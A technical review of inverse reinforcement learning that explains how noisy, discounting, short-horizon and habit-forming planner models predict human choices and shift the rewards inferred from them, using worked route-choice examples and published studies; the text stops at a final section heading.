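# How well noisy, biased and bounded planner models predict human behaviour, and what rewards they infer

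## Fitting a reward and a planner to human behaviour, and scoring the fit

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what a person wants from what the person does. An observer records some behaviour, such as the turns a driver takes, and looks for the reward function that best explains it. A reward function assigns a number to each situation, action or outcome to represent how much the person values it. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to Rudolf Kálmán, who posed it in 1964 as inverse optimal control. Economists later studied it as structural estimation, and roboticists and cognitive scientists now work on it too.

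To predict behaviour from a reward, a modeller must also assume how a person gets from what they value to what they do next. This assumed procedure is called the planner. The textbook planner always finds the best action, but people slip, look only a few steps ahead, give in to temptation, act on false beliefs, stop searching too early and misjudge risks. Researchers have defined planners that reproduce each of these failings.

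Any such planner predicts a person's choices and attributes a reward to that person. Accurate predictions do not guarantee that the attributed reward is correct. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict the smoking very well and still miss what the smoker values.

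### A driver at a junction

Barnes and colleagues model Google Maps users as choosing a route one turn at a time. The state is the road segment a driver is on, the actions are the turns available from it, and the trip ends in a destination state that adds no further reward. Transport researchers call a nearly identical model recursive route choice. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, explain that modelling a trip as a sequence of turns removes the need to list possible paths. A real network contains an enormous number of overlapping paths, and the analyst cannot see which of them a traveller considered.

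Some invented numbers will help. Going straight on at junction A reaches the station in 5 minutes. Turning left leads in 2 minutes to junction B, from which one street reaches the station in 2 minutes and another in 3. Suppose the driver cares about time and nothing else, so that the reward of a segment is minus its minutes. The value of a state is the total reward still to come if the driver continues well from there, which for B is −2. The value of an action adds the reward of the next segment to the value of the state it leads to:

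$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s')$$

Turning left is worth −2 − 2 = −4, and going straight on is worth −5. On a larger map, the planner repeats this addition at each junction, working backwards from the destination. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a perfect planner's policy gives turning left at A a probability of 1.

The most common imperfect planner is the Boltzmann-rational model, which picks each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its value:

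$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

The rationality coefficient $\beta$ controls how random the driver's choices are. The driver turns at random when $\beta$ is zero and almost never errs when it is large. With $\beta = 1$, the driver turns left 73% of the time. Versions of the model differ in how they value the junction ahead.

That driver is a full-horizon planner, who counts all reward up to the end of the trip. A driver with a truncated horizon of one segment would compare only 2 minutes with 5 and turn left 95% of the time. Both ways of planning can be described by a discount function $d(t)$, the weight on reward that arrives $t$ steps from now. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers three such functions: exponential discounting, $\gamma^t$; hyperbolic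 discounting, $1/(1+kt)$; and bounded planning, which gives full weight up to step $n$ and none afterwards.

The same example can be used in reverse, to infer a reward from behaviour. Suppose the modeller observes 73% left turns and knows the driver's reward for every street except the side street between A and B. Under the full-horizon planner, the inferred reward for that street is −2, which is correct. Under the one-segment planner, the side street has to be only one unit better than the main road, so the inferred reward is −4, and the driver appears to dislike the street twice as much as its length warrants. The difference between the two inferred rewards is the reward shift, the change that comes from changing the planner alone. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that very mild errors in the assumed planner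 can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

### The likelihood of a set of choices

To fit a model, the modeller multiplies together the probabilities that its policy gives to the actions the person took:

$$L(r, \text{planner}) = \prod_{t} P(a_t \mid s_t;\, r, \text{planner})$$

A trip that turns left at A and then takes the shorter street at B has likelihood 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53 under the full-horizon model with $\beta = 1$. Fitting means searching for the reward that maximises this product over all recorded trips. Every factor depends on the planner, so computing a reward's likelihood requires a planner model.

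Most work fixes the planner in advance and searches over rewards. Evans and colleagues instead fit both at once. They describe a person by a utility function (the reward), a set of beliefs, a type of discounting, a discount rate and a noise level, and use Bayes' rule to compute how probable each combination is, given the observed actions. One can also learn the planner from data, as *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) did with simulated demonstrators.

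Fitting the reward and the planner jointly better reflects the modeller's uncertainty, but changes in one can offset changes in the other. For example, doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves every probability the same, so the modeller has to fix one or the other by convention. The reward can also absorb errors that have nothing to do with preferences. In Nottingham, Barnes and colleagues found a street that the map wrongly marked as private because of a gate, though the gate was never closed. Drivers used the street, and the model accounted for this with a large positive reward on the gated segment. Tran and colleagues list six explanations for a driver who avoids a toll road, including a school deadline, missing information, a gap in the GPS record and congestion from other travellers, and point out that an unrestricted reward could absorb all six.

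### Scoring on choices the model has not seen

A flexible enough model can fit almost any record of past choices, so the score that counts comes from choices left out of the fitting. Two scores are common. The held-out negative log-likelihood is the average of minus the log probability that the fitted model gave to each of the $N$ choices:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(a_i \mid s_i)$$

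A lower score is better, and a score of zero would mean that the model assigned probability 1 to every choice. Top-1 accuracy is the share of held-out choices that match the model's most probable action.

The likelihood score can be compared with that of a uniform guess, which gives each of $K$ actions a probability of $1/K$ and so scores $\ln K$, or 0.69 for two actions and 1.61 for five. Where the number of actions varies from state to state, the baseline is the average of $\ln K$. A model that scores above this baseline predicts worse than uniform guessing. The baseline is easy to beat, because people seldom use all actions equally and a model that had learnt only the overall frequencies would do better.

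A model can match more human actions than another and still have a worse likelihood. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had 52 people steer a pedestrian across simulated roads with five possible actions. One of the models they fitted was standard adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward to distinguish human actions from a policy's actions while the policy learns from that reward. It matched 54.9% of held-out actions, while a simple rule based on time to collision matched 48.5%. But the rule had the lower negative log-likelihood, 1.17 against 15.67 for the learned model. A uniform guess would score $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$, so the learned model's loss was almost ten times that of guessing.

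The model is right more than half the time but scores badly on log probability, which penalises confident misses more heavily. Accuracy counts all misses equally. If the correct predictions added almost nothing to the penalty, the 45% that missed must have had an average log probability of about −35, which corresponds to a probability of around one in a quadrillion, so the model in effect ruled out nearly half of what people did. Some of this may come from the training method, which never optimises the likelihood directly, so the score doesn't cleanly test the assumption that people plan over the full horizon.

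Barnes and colleagues also found that exact matches can improve while likelihood worsens, in driving routes from nine metropolitan areas. They fitted a standard noisy planner first with a simple linear reward and then with a separate free reward for every edge of the road graph. The share of routes the model matched exactly rose from 45.2% to 49.2%, but the negative log-likelihood worsened from 4.44 to 26.75. Combining free edge rewards with a neural network lowered it to 2.89, with 50.1% of routes matched.

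Which score to trust depends on the use. A navigation service shows the user one best route, so its probabilities can be inaccurate as long as the top suggestion is good. Inferring a reward requires more accurate probabilities, because in a Boltzmann model they reflect the size of the preference. For example, the two readings of the same street differed only in whether the probability at junction A was 73% or 95%. But a model can achieve a good likelihood without a reward. Behaviour cloning predicts actions directly from states, with neither a reward nor a planner. It had the best likelihood (0.948) and accuracy (68.9%) of any model in Kim and colleagues' pedestrian task, but it doesn't explain what the pedestrians wanted.

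### What to hold out

A score also depends on which choices the modeller holds out from fitting. The easiest test holds out episodes. Kim and colleagues held out 8 of the 40 road layouts that all their pedestrians had faced, so the models predicted how the same people would act in new layouts of the same task. Barnes and colleagues split two weeks of trips by date, so the roads and many of the habits were the same in both sets.

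Holding out people is harder, because the fitted reward and planner must then predict the choices of someone whose data were not used in the fit. Holding out task conditions (new delays, new prices, a closed road) is usually harder still, and it tests the planner most directly. Within one condition, errors in the planner and the reward can cancel out, as they did for the one-segment driver, but they would have to cancel out again in the new condition for the predictions to stay accurate. Barnes and colleagues partly tested this by applying the reward learnt in one region to the roads of another, and performance fell. However, the people changed along with the roads, so the drop may reflect local tastes.

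*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) gives some evidence on whether new people or new lotteries hurt prediction more. It compares economic models with black-box learning algorithms at predicting the guaranteed sum that a person values as much as a lottery. When the training and test data came from the same pool of subjects, the black boxes did slightly better for most pools. When the models had to transfer from one dataset to another, the black boxes' likely errors covered a wider range and reached much higher than those of the economic models. But the methods were almost indistinguishable among datasets that used the same lotteries, so the gap came mostly from new lotteries rather than new people.

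According to Tran and colleagues, held-out trips show only how well a model predicts behaviour for the population, network and actions in the data, while testing in a different domain measures how well it generalises. They hold that only interventions, or data from an agent whose reward is known, can show whether the inferred reward is correct.

### Three discounters who look alike

An invented example shows how much can be learned from a new condition. A person chooses repeatedly between a reward of 1 now and a reward of $R$ three steps later, and takes the smaller, immediate one 70% of the time. The modeller assumes a Boltzmann planner with $\beta = 1$ and wants to infer $R$, the value the person places on the later reward.

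With two options, the Boltzmann formula makes the log odds of the choice, $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847$, equal to the difference in discounted value, $1 - d(3)R$. Hence $d(3)R = 0.153$, whatever the planner. The inferred $R$ is 0.15 for a person who does not discount ($d(3) = 1$), 1.22 for exponential discounting at 0.5 per step ($d(3) = 0.125$), and 0.61 for hyperbolic discounting with $k = 1$ ($d(3) = 1/4$). All three models reproduce the 70% exactly and would score the same on any number of further choices of the same kind.

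If both options come three steps later, the person chooses between 1 after three steps and $R$ after six. The value differences are then 0.847 without discounting, 0.125 − 1.22/64 = 0.106 for the exponential discounter, and 1/4 − 0.61/7 = 0.163 for the hyperbolic one. Suppose the person takes the smaller reward 53% of the time.

| Assumed discounting | Inferred $R$ | Predicted share taking the smaller reward, both delayed | Held-out loss if 53% do | Predicted share if both come at once |
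|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 70% | 0.755 | 70% |
| Exponential, 0.5 per step | 1.22 | 53% | 0.691 | 44% |
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1+d) | 0.61 | 54% | 0.692 | 60% |

The model without discounting does worse than a coin flip, which scores $\ln 2 = 0.693$, so the modeller can drop it. Top-1 accuracy would not have shown this, because all three models assign the smaller reward the higher probability and therefore all score 53%.

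The other two models' predictions differ by about 1.4 percentage points, and an experimenter would need about 5,000 choices for that gap to exceed two standard errors. Yet the models differ on a basic point, which is whether the person values the later reward at more or less than 1. If the experimenter instead offered 1 and $R$ with no delay on either, the models would predict 44% and 60%, and about 45 choices would separate them. So changing the task helps only where the rival planners predict different choices, and the experimenter has to work out beforehand where they do. Records of everyday behaviour may not contain such a condition.

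Even rejecting the first model required assuming that the person values the later reward equally whether it comes after three steps or six. If $R$ can vary with the date, the undiscounted model also fits the new condition, with $R = 0.88$. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) prove more generally that, for any assumed discount factors, some utility function reproduces the choice probabilities exactly. That function is unique once the modeller sets the utility of one option to zero. Their construction starts in the last period, where there is no future to consider and the log odds give the utilities directly. One period earlier, the log odds give differences in total value. The assumed discount factors and the utilities already found determine the future part of those differences, and the remainder is treated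 as current utility, so wrong discount factors never produce a contradiction.

Economists address this by imposing exclusion restrictions, which require that some variation in future payoffs leaves current payoffs unchanged. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that one such restriction narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, though not always to a single one. Precision is a separate problem. In the later paper's model, one factor discounts the whole future relative to the present and another discounts each further step. In simulations, the product of the two was estimated far more precisely than either factor alone. Abbring and colleagues suggest building the analysis around preference reversals instead, where a person's ranking of two rewards due at different dates changes as both move further into the future.

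The hyperbolic discounter in the table never reverses its preference, since with $R = 0.61$ it prefers the smaller reward at every delay. That result depends on the noise setting. If the modeller had assumed $\beta = 2$, the same 70% would have implied $R = 2.31$, and the hyperbolic model would have predicted a reversal in the delayed condition, with 46% taking the smaller reward. The exponential model's prediction would still have been 53%.

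## Random noise around the best action

The Boltzmann-rational model uses a single number, $\beta$, to represent every way a person can miss the best action, and this number also fixes the scale of the inferred reward. Setting $\beta$ to 2 instead of 1 changed whether the hyperbolic discounter reversed its preference.

### Noise on turns and noise on whole routes

Modellers use the Boltzmann formula in two forms. One applies it to each action separately, as at junction A, where the driver turned left 73% of the time with $\beta = 1$. The other applies it to whole trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions:

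$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{\beta R(\tau')}}$$

Here $R(\tau)$ is the total reward along trajectory $\tau$. The driver has three routes to the station: straight on in 5 minutes, left and then the shorter street in 4, or left and then the longer street in 5. The formula gives the 4-minute route a probability of 58% and the other two 21% each, so the driver now turns left 79% of the time. The increase comes from the longer street at B, which gives the left turn a second route to the station.

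This doesn't require drivers to pick a route from a list before setting off. As Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, explain, the trajectory form describes the same behaviour as a single turn-by-turn policy, known as the maximum-entropy policy. That policy applies the Boltzmann formula at each junction but gives the junction ahead a "soft" value:

$$V_{\text{soft}}(s) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \sum_{a} e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

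The soft value of B is −1.69 instead of −2. It equals the average reward that a noisy driver collects from B, −2.27, plus a bonus of 0.58 for the randomness of the choice there. Adding an exit to a junction therefore raises its soft value, even if the exit is slow. A driver who foresaw the mistakes at B but got no bonus for randomness would turn left only 67.5% of the time. So "the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$" can give at least three different predictions for the same driver and reward.

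The name "maximum entropy" comes from a separate derivation. Of all the distributions over trajectories with a given average reward, this one has the highest entropy, meaning that it adds no assumptions about behaviour beyond that average. But when chance affects where an action leads, people can't directly choose a trajectory. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) therefore models demonstrations one action at a time, using soft values.

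### Paying to depart from a default

The formula also follows from a story about effort. Suppose a person starts from a default policy $\pi_0$ and pays a cost for moving away from it. The person picks the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, Q(a) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $\pi$ is from the default $\pi_0$. The solution is $\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{\beta Q(a)}$, which is the Boltzmann model when $\pi_0(a)$ is the same for every action.

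At junction A, tossing a coin earns −4.5 on average and carries no effort penalty. Always turning left earns −4 but carries a penalty of 0.69, for a net −4.69, which is worse than the coin toss. Turning left 73% of the time earns −4.27 on average with a penalty of 0.11, and the net of −4.38 is the best any policy can achieve. On this reading, the driver's wrong turns are a reasonable way to save effort, and a higher $\beta$ means a smaller penalty on effort. Models with an explicit search budget offer a competing explanation of the same errors.

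The default matters as much as $\beta$ does. Suppose that, by habit alone, the driver would go straight on nine times out of ten. With $\beta = 1$, the driver then turns left only 23% of the time, although the left turn is still a minute quicker. A modeller who assumes an even default and knows every other reward would mistake the habit for a dislike of the side street, and infer a reward of −4.2 for it instead of −2. The difference of 2.2 is $\ln 9$, the log odds of the habit.

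### What the model assumes about mistakes

The ratio between the probabilities of two actions is $e^{\beta (Q(a) - Q(b))}$, so for a fixed $\beta$ it depends only on the difference in their values. Under this model, a wrong turn that adds a minute to the trip is equally likely at a junction the driver passes daily and at one the driver has never seen, and equally likely whether or not it looks like the right turn.

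The model also assumes that mistakes are independent over time. Laidlaw and Dragan derive from the trajectory form that, given the current state, earlier actions don't change the predicted probability of the next one. In their example, a commuter takes route A to work four days running although route B is shorter. If the modeller knows the commuter's reward, the Boltzmann model still confidently predicts route B on the fifth day.

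If the modeller doesn't know the reward, a repeated error affects the reward they infer. Suppose a commuter takes route A out of habit, although it is longer and worth one unit less than the alternative. With $\beta = 1$, the model gives route A a probability of 27% on any one morning and about 0.5% on four mornings in a row. Because the model cannot represent a habit, a modeller who is free to change the reward will conclude that the commuter likes route A.

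### What a fitted β does to the reward

Choices reveal only the product of $\beta$ and the reward, so a driver who turns left 88% of the time may care twice as much about a minute as one who does so 73% of the time, or may be half as noisy. We can still infer the ratio between one person's rewards, such as how many minutes a driver would give up to avoid a pound in tolls. Comparing the strength of two people's preferences requires a further assumption about their noise.

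Many modellers leave $\beta$ out, which sets it to 1. Others fix the size of the reward instead. Ghosal and colleagues fix the reward's size and also calibrate $\beta$ by telling a person what to aim for, recording the person's choices and fitting $\beta$ to them. They then use that $\beta$ for choices made for an unknown reward. This assumes that people are as noisy when pursuing an assigned goal as when pursuing their own.

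If the assumed $\beta$ is too high, a single mistake can leave a modeller almost certain of the wrong reward. Suppose the modeller considers two rewards equally plausible, one that favours the quicker street by one unit and one that favours the slower street by the same amount. The first is true, but the driver takes the slower street once by mistake. The modeller then gives the wrong reward a probability of 73% with $\beta = 1$ and 99.3% with $\beta = 5$. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that, after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises.

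They also argue that a low $\beta$ does no harm when the person never errs, because the true reward then maximises the likelihood whatever $\beta$ the modeller assumes. That seems too strong. If a driver always takes a street that is better by one unit, a reward that makes it better by two gives that choice a higher probability, 88% against 73%. Perfect choices are never evidence against the right ordering of the options, but a modeller who assumes too low a $\beta$ can still misjudge the size of the differences.

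### Fitting β to simulated choosers

Ghosal and colleagues tested this on a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, with a reward for each of four colours and 1,000 candidate rewards to choose from. A simulated person gave one of three types of feedback: demonstrations (walks across the grid), comparisons (choices between two finished walks) or emergency stops (the point where a robot should halt). The researchers fitted $\beta$ to five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards, then inferred an unknown reward from five more.

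Their main score was normalised regret. It is 0 if acting on the inferred reward earns as much as acting on the true one, and 1 if it earns no more than a random policy. They compared a fitted $\beta$ with a default of 1 and with an "oracle" given the exact rule the simulated person used to choose.

When the simulated people were Boltzmann-rational, calibration recovered $\beta$ to within about 0.05 on average, and the fitted model did about as well as the oracle. The default $\beta$ did much worse when people were noisier than it implied, but hardly worse when they were less noisy. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that modellers who are unsure of $\beta$ should err towards a low value.

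This advice is better suited to a robot that has to act well on the inferred reward than to a researcher measuring preferences. When Ghosal and colleagues scored the inferred rewards by their squared distance from the true ones, underestimating $\beta$ raised the error, even though regret stayed low. They point out that reward values can differ a good deal and still lead to the same behaviour.

They also simulated people with systematic biases, which no value of $\beta$ describes exactly. Some discounted the future too steeply, some attended mostly to the best moment of a walk, and some overrated the chance of good outcomes. For people with the first two biases combined, the default had a regret of 0.37, the fitted model 0.11 and the oracle 0.05. Each figure is uncertain by about 0.1, so the gap between the fitted model and the oracle may not be real. Treating a bias as noise therefore prevented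 most of the regret in this case, but it didn't help with optimism, where the fitted model did no better than the default.

The results for extreme discounting show most directly that a good fit need not imply a correct reward. With a discount factor of 0.1 per step, Boltzmann policies reproduced the simulated behaviour almost exactly, and the fitted $\beta$ barely changed from one reward to another, but the inferred reward was worse than the oracle's. People who look barely a step ahead behave much the same under many rewards, so nearly every candidate reward fitted their behaviour equally well.

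### Seven people on the same grid

The human test had only seven participants, aged 21 to 58, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. Ghosal and colleagues deliberately made demonstrations hard by having the marker move six times a second and keep sliding in its last direction if the person pressed nothing. Comparisons had no time limit, and the screen showed how many steps each walk spent on each colour.

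The researchers fitted $\beta$ on four of a person's rewards and inferred the fifth, which gave 35 trials. For demonstrations, the fitted $\beta$ led to lower regret than $\beta = 1$ (p = 0.02). For comparisons, it made no significant difference (p = 0.34), because people answered them almost perfectly, so there was little noise to model.

The gain was clearest (p = 0.0001) when a program chose which type of feedback to ask for next, because it then used $\beta$ both to pick the question and to interpret the answer. In the simulations, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when people were very noisy, and less informative when they were accurate. A program that assumes both types of feedback are equally noisy can therefore keep asking for demonstrations from someone who cannot steer.

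If the significance tests treated all 35 trials as independent, the p-values are too small, because the trials come from only seven people. The baseline was also weak. It used a default $\beta$ of 1, which is an arbitrary choice when the scale of the reward is arbitrary. Fitting one $\beta$ to everybody would have given a stronger baseline. The study still supports the conclusions that the same people can be much noisier in one kind of task than in another, and that ignoring this makes the inferred reward worse.

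### Noise on policies

A fitted $\beta$ still treats a habit as a run of coincidences. Laidlaw and Dragan keep the exponential formula but apply it to policies, so that a person draws a whole way of behaving at the start and then sticks to it:

$$P(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns. This distribution is called the Boltzmann policy distribution. An observer uses it as a prior, then applies Bayes' rule to shift probability towards the policies that fit the person's actions.

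In a version with only two policies, a commuter has a habit of taking either the shorter or the longer route and follows it on 90% of days. The observer gives the longer-route habit a prior probability of 27%. The observer then expects the longer route with a probability of 32% on the first day, 71% after seeing the commuter take it once and 90% after seeing it four times. Under the Boltzmann model, the prediction would stay at 27%.

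It changes the inferred reward too. Suppose the observer doesn't know which route the commuter prefers, but assumes a 73% chance that the commuter's habit matches the preference. After four days on route A, the probability that the commuter prefers A is 98% under the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, but 73% under the two-habit model, because four days of one habit are hardly more informative than one day. Further days on the same road would add almost nothing, so to learn more the observer would have to see the commuter somewhere new.

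A real task has far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes a state and a list of random numbers and returns action probabilities. Each list of numbers defines one policy. Training favours policies that earn a high return, and penalises the network when its distribution of policies departs from a default distribution, in which most policies nearly always take the same action in the same state. They then draw 50,000 policies, run each one once, and train a second network on these runs to predict the next action from everything that came before it. The procedure needs the reward but no human data.

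### Predicting people in Overcooked

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen. Each player has six actions, including staying put, and a game lasts about 1,200 steps, or three minutes. The models predicted each action from the game so far. Behaviour cloning was trained on a separate set of human games, while the policy distribution and the Boltzmann model used only the rules of the game and the reward.

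The experiments used three kitchens: Cramped Room, where the players get in each other's way; Coordination Ring, where they have to circulate around a counter; and Forced Coordination, where they must pass ingredients across a counter that separates them. The models ranked in the same order in all three. The Boltzmann model and a policy trained to play optimally with a copy of itself both predicted people no better than random guessing. The policy distribution predicted them almost as well as behaviour cloning.

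There are two reasons to be cautious about the "no better than random" result. First, most of the recorded actions were "stay". Each step lasted about 150 milliseconds, so many of these were probably reaction time, which has little to do with planning. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed the "stay" actions, the Boltzmann model predicted better, though still worse than the policy distribution and behaviour cloning. Those two had similar likelihoods, with behaviour cloning slightly more accurate. Second, a prior over random policies, which used no information about the reward, predicted almost as well as the best models with the "stay" actions included, but poorly without them.

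Second, the researchers set $\beta$ to 10 for both models instead of fitting it to the players. A fitted $\beta$ can always match random guessing on the data used for fitting, because $\beta = 0$ is random guessing. They chose 10 because it was the noisiest setting at which play still earned more than a negligible return. This suggests that a Boltzmann planner as unpredictable from step to step as people are would hardly ever deliver a soup, whereas people do deliver them. When the same errors repeat, they can be frequent without ruining a plan, unlike independent errors.

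A network that started untrained and learnt from each action during the game generally did worse than the policy distribution, so adapting to the player was not enough and knowing the reward also helped. Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial partners on each model and tested them only with a simulated human. Partners trained on the policy distribution did consistently better than those trained on the Boltzmann model, though in Forced Coordination they did not always beat partners trained with behaviour cloning.

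The reward was known in all of these tests, and Laidlaw and Dragan left reward inference to later work. They argue that if the Boltzmann model cannot explain people whose reward is known, it will be impossible to infer the right reward with it. The biased simulations on the coloured grid suggest that the problem is less severe, since a badly specified model with a fitted $\beta$ still recovered rewards good enough to act on. But the simulated people were not programmed to form habits, and the Boltzmann model performs worst on habitual behaviour.

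### Options that resemble each other

The Boltzmann model counts every option separately, even when a person would regard several of them as one. If the map lists the shorter street at B twice, once for each lane, the driver's probability of turning left under the trajectory form rises from 79% to 87%, though nothing the driver cares about has changed. A modeller who used this map and observed 79% left turns would infer a reward of −2.55 for the side street instead of −2. Tran and colleagues point out that real road networks are full of overlapping paths, so the problem also arises with accurate maps.

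*LESS is More* (2020), by Andreea Bobu and colleagues, corrects for this by dividing the weight of each trajectory by the number of trajectories like it:

$$P(\tau) \propto \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} s(\tau, \tau')}$$

The function $s$ measures how similar two trajectories are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The duplicated street has two identical copies, so each copy's weight is halved and the driver's probability of turning left returns to 79%.

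In a study with 80 people choosing between paths, 41% took the path on the left. The Boltzmann model predicted 23%, and LESS, which corrects that model for similarity between paths, predicted 47.5%. If each person chose once, the sampling error is about 5.5 percentage points, so the result rules out the Boltzmann figure but not the LESS one. The gap between the LESS prediction and the result, if real, would mean that people treat similar paths as partly separate options. LESS's predictions also depend on the similarity measure, which the modeller has to choose.

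The evidence on inferred rewards is weaker. LESS recovered rewards more accurately in simulations, where Bobu and colleagues knew the true reward. They did not know the true reward for the 12 people who gave demonstrations by guiding a robot arm, so they could compare only how robust the two models' inferences were. The model that was more robust with single demonstrations was less robust when they pooled the data. So there is good evidence that similarity affects which path people choose, but the human data do not show whether correcting for it makes the inferred reward more accurate.

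### A different β for each state or person

Some situations are harder than others, and a single $\beta$ cannot reflect that. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces it with a function of the state:

$$P(\tau) \propto e^{\sum_{s \in \tau} \beta(s)\, r(s)}$$

Using a separate $\beta$ for every state makes the identification problem worse. The modeller, who already couldn't determine the overall scale of the reward with one $\beta$, now can't determine the scale at any individual state, and so can't tell a junction that confuses a driver from one the driver doesn't care about. Also, because $\beta(s)$ multiplies the reward of the state itself, a person who is noisy in a dangerous place will seem less concerned to avoid going there.

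Lerner's remedy is to observe several people who share a goal but differ in where they are skilled, so that one reward has to explain everyone's behaviour. This still isn't enough if the reward and $\beta$ can be any functions of the state, since doubling a state's reward and halving everyone's $\beta$ there changes no prediction. Lerner also assumes that both are weighted sums of a few features of the state, and it is mainly this restriction that allows the reward to be separated from $\beta$.

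Lerner recovered the settings of simulated agents that followed the model exactly in a small grid world, but did not collect systematic results. Lerner also planned to fit the model to Overcooked games played by 88 people and compare its predictions with those of the Boltzmann model and the policy distribution, but got no results from the experiments. The evidence from people is therefore indirect. Ghosal and colleagues needed different values of $\beta$ for demonstrations and comparisons in the coloured-grid study, but did not test whether a separate $\beta$ for each person predicts better than a shared one.

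## Short planning horizons in routes and on the road

A driver who often misses the quickest route may be looking only a short way ahead. Modellers have built this short-sightedness into planners by giving later rewards less weight, ignoring rewards beyond some point, or having the planner compare every nearby path and use a simple rule for the rest of the trip.

### Discounted, truncated and receding horizons

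A discounted planner multiplies the value of the next state by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$Q_\gamma(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma V_\gamma(s')$$

A reward $k$ steps away therefore has a weight of $\gamma^k$. A planner with a truncated horizon of $n$ steps adds up only the next $n$ rewards:

$$Q_n(s,a) = r(s,a) + V_{n-1}(s'), \qquad V_0(s) = 0$$

Kim and colleagues prove that no discount factor can reproduce truncated weights, because $\gamma^k$ is positive for every $k$ and the truncated weights drop to exactly zero.

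Strict truncation works badly for long trips. Every street costs time, so a driver whose destination lies beyond the horizon would simply take the quickest next few streets, even if they led the wrong way. As *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* notes, MacGlashan and Littman (2015) made this assumption of zero reward beyond the horizon. Barnes and colleagues instead start from the total reward of the best route to the destination, and then apply the soft value update from the maximum-entropy policy $H$ times:

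$$V_0(s) = \max_{\tau \text{ from } s} R(\tau), \qquad V_h(s) = \ln \sum_a e^{\,r(s,a) + V_{h-1}(s')}$$

This is a receding horizon, because the $H$ steps move forward with the driver. At junction A with $\beta = 1$, the three kinds of short-sightedness give the following results.

| Planner | Share turning left | Inferred reward for the side street if 73% turn left |
|---|---|---|
| Full horizon, Boltzmann at each turn | 73% | −2 |
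| Discount factor of 0.5 per segment | 88% | −3 |
| Truncated after one segment | 95% | −4 |
| Receding horizon, $H = 2$ | 79% | −2.3 |

The full-horizon and truncated drivers are the two from the first example. The discounted driver gives only partial weight to the two minutes after junction B, so its results fall between theirs. The receding-horizon driver considers the whole trip. Its reward shifts slightly because the soft value gives junction B a bonus for having two exits.

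The length of a step depends on the map. If the map divided every street into one-minute segments, the driver with a discount factor of 0.5 would value the left turn at −1.88 and the main road at −1.94, and would turn left 52% of the time instead of 88%. A fitted discount factor or horizon therefore depends on the map as well as the person, and modellers cannot reuse it on a map with shorter segments.

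### How far ahead pedestrians look when choosing a path

Transport researchers have fitted discount factors to real paths, starting from the recursive logit, a turn-by-turn model of route choice. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) describes it as equivalent to a multinomial logit over every possible path, which is the Boltzmann model applied to whole trajectories. Oyama and Hato (2017) added a discount factor to the recursive logit. When the factor is below 1, the two models are no longer equivalent, and two paths with the same total reward can have different probabilities.

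*Global path preference and local response* (2023) fitted three models of pedestrians' path choices with discount factors from 0.90 to 1. The models fit slightly better with factors between 0.96 and 0.99 than with no discounting (a factor of 1). Below 0.96 they fit worse than with no discounting, and increasingly so as the factor fell. With a factor of 0.96, the weight given to a link in the path halves about every 17 links ahead, and with 0.99 it halves about every 69. So these pedestrians seem to have planned well beyond the next corner.

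The slight improvement is weak evidence that the pedestrians discounted at all. The researchers measured fit on the same data they used for estimation, and on that data the best-fitting discount factor can never do worse than a factor of 1. The paper concludes that discounting did not describe the pedestrians better.

It found it more useful to separate attributes that people consider over the whole path from those they perceive only locally. A pedestrian may know from memory how long each street is but notice only at the corner which one is shady, so no single planning horizon describes how they treat both distance and shade. A modeller who assumed that the pedestrian foresaw everything would take the lack of detours towards shady streets as a sign that the pedestrian cares little about shade, even though the pedestrian picks the shady street at each corner.

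Route-choice researchers have a held-out test that could be used to test discount factors. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) used GPS records from cars in Borlänge, Sweden. It fitted each model to a random 80% of the paths and scored it on the other 20%, repeating this 20 times. It compared the standard recursive logit, a version with a penalty for choice aversion and a version that corrects for overlapping paths, none of which has a short horizon. A random split also puts the same roads in both the fitting and test data. Fitting on short trips and testing on long ones would test a discount factor better, because the predictions of planners with different discount factors should differ more when more of the trip lies far ahead.

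### Ten noisy turns in Google Maps

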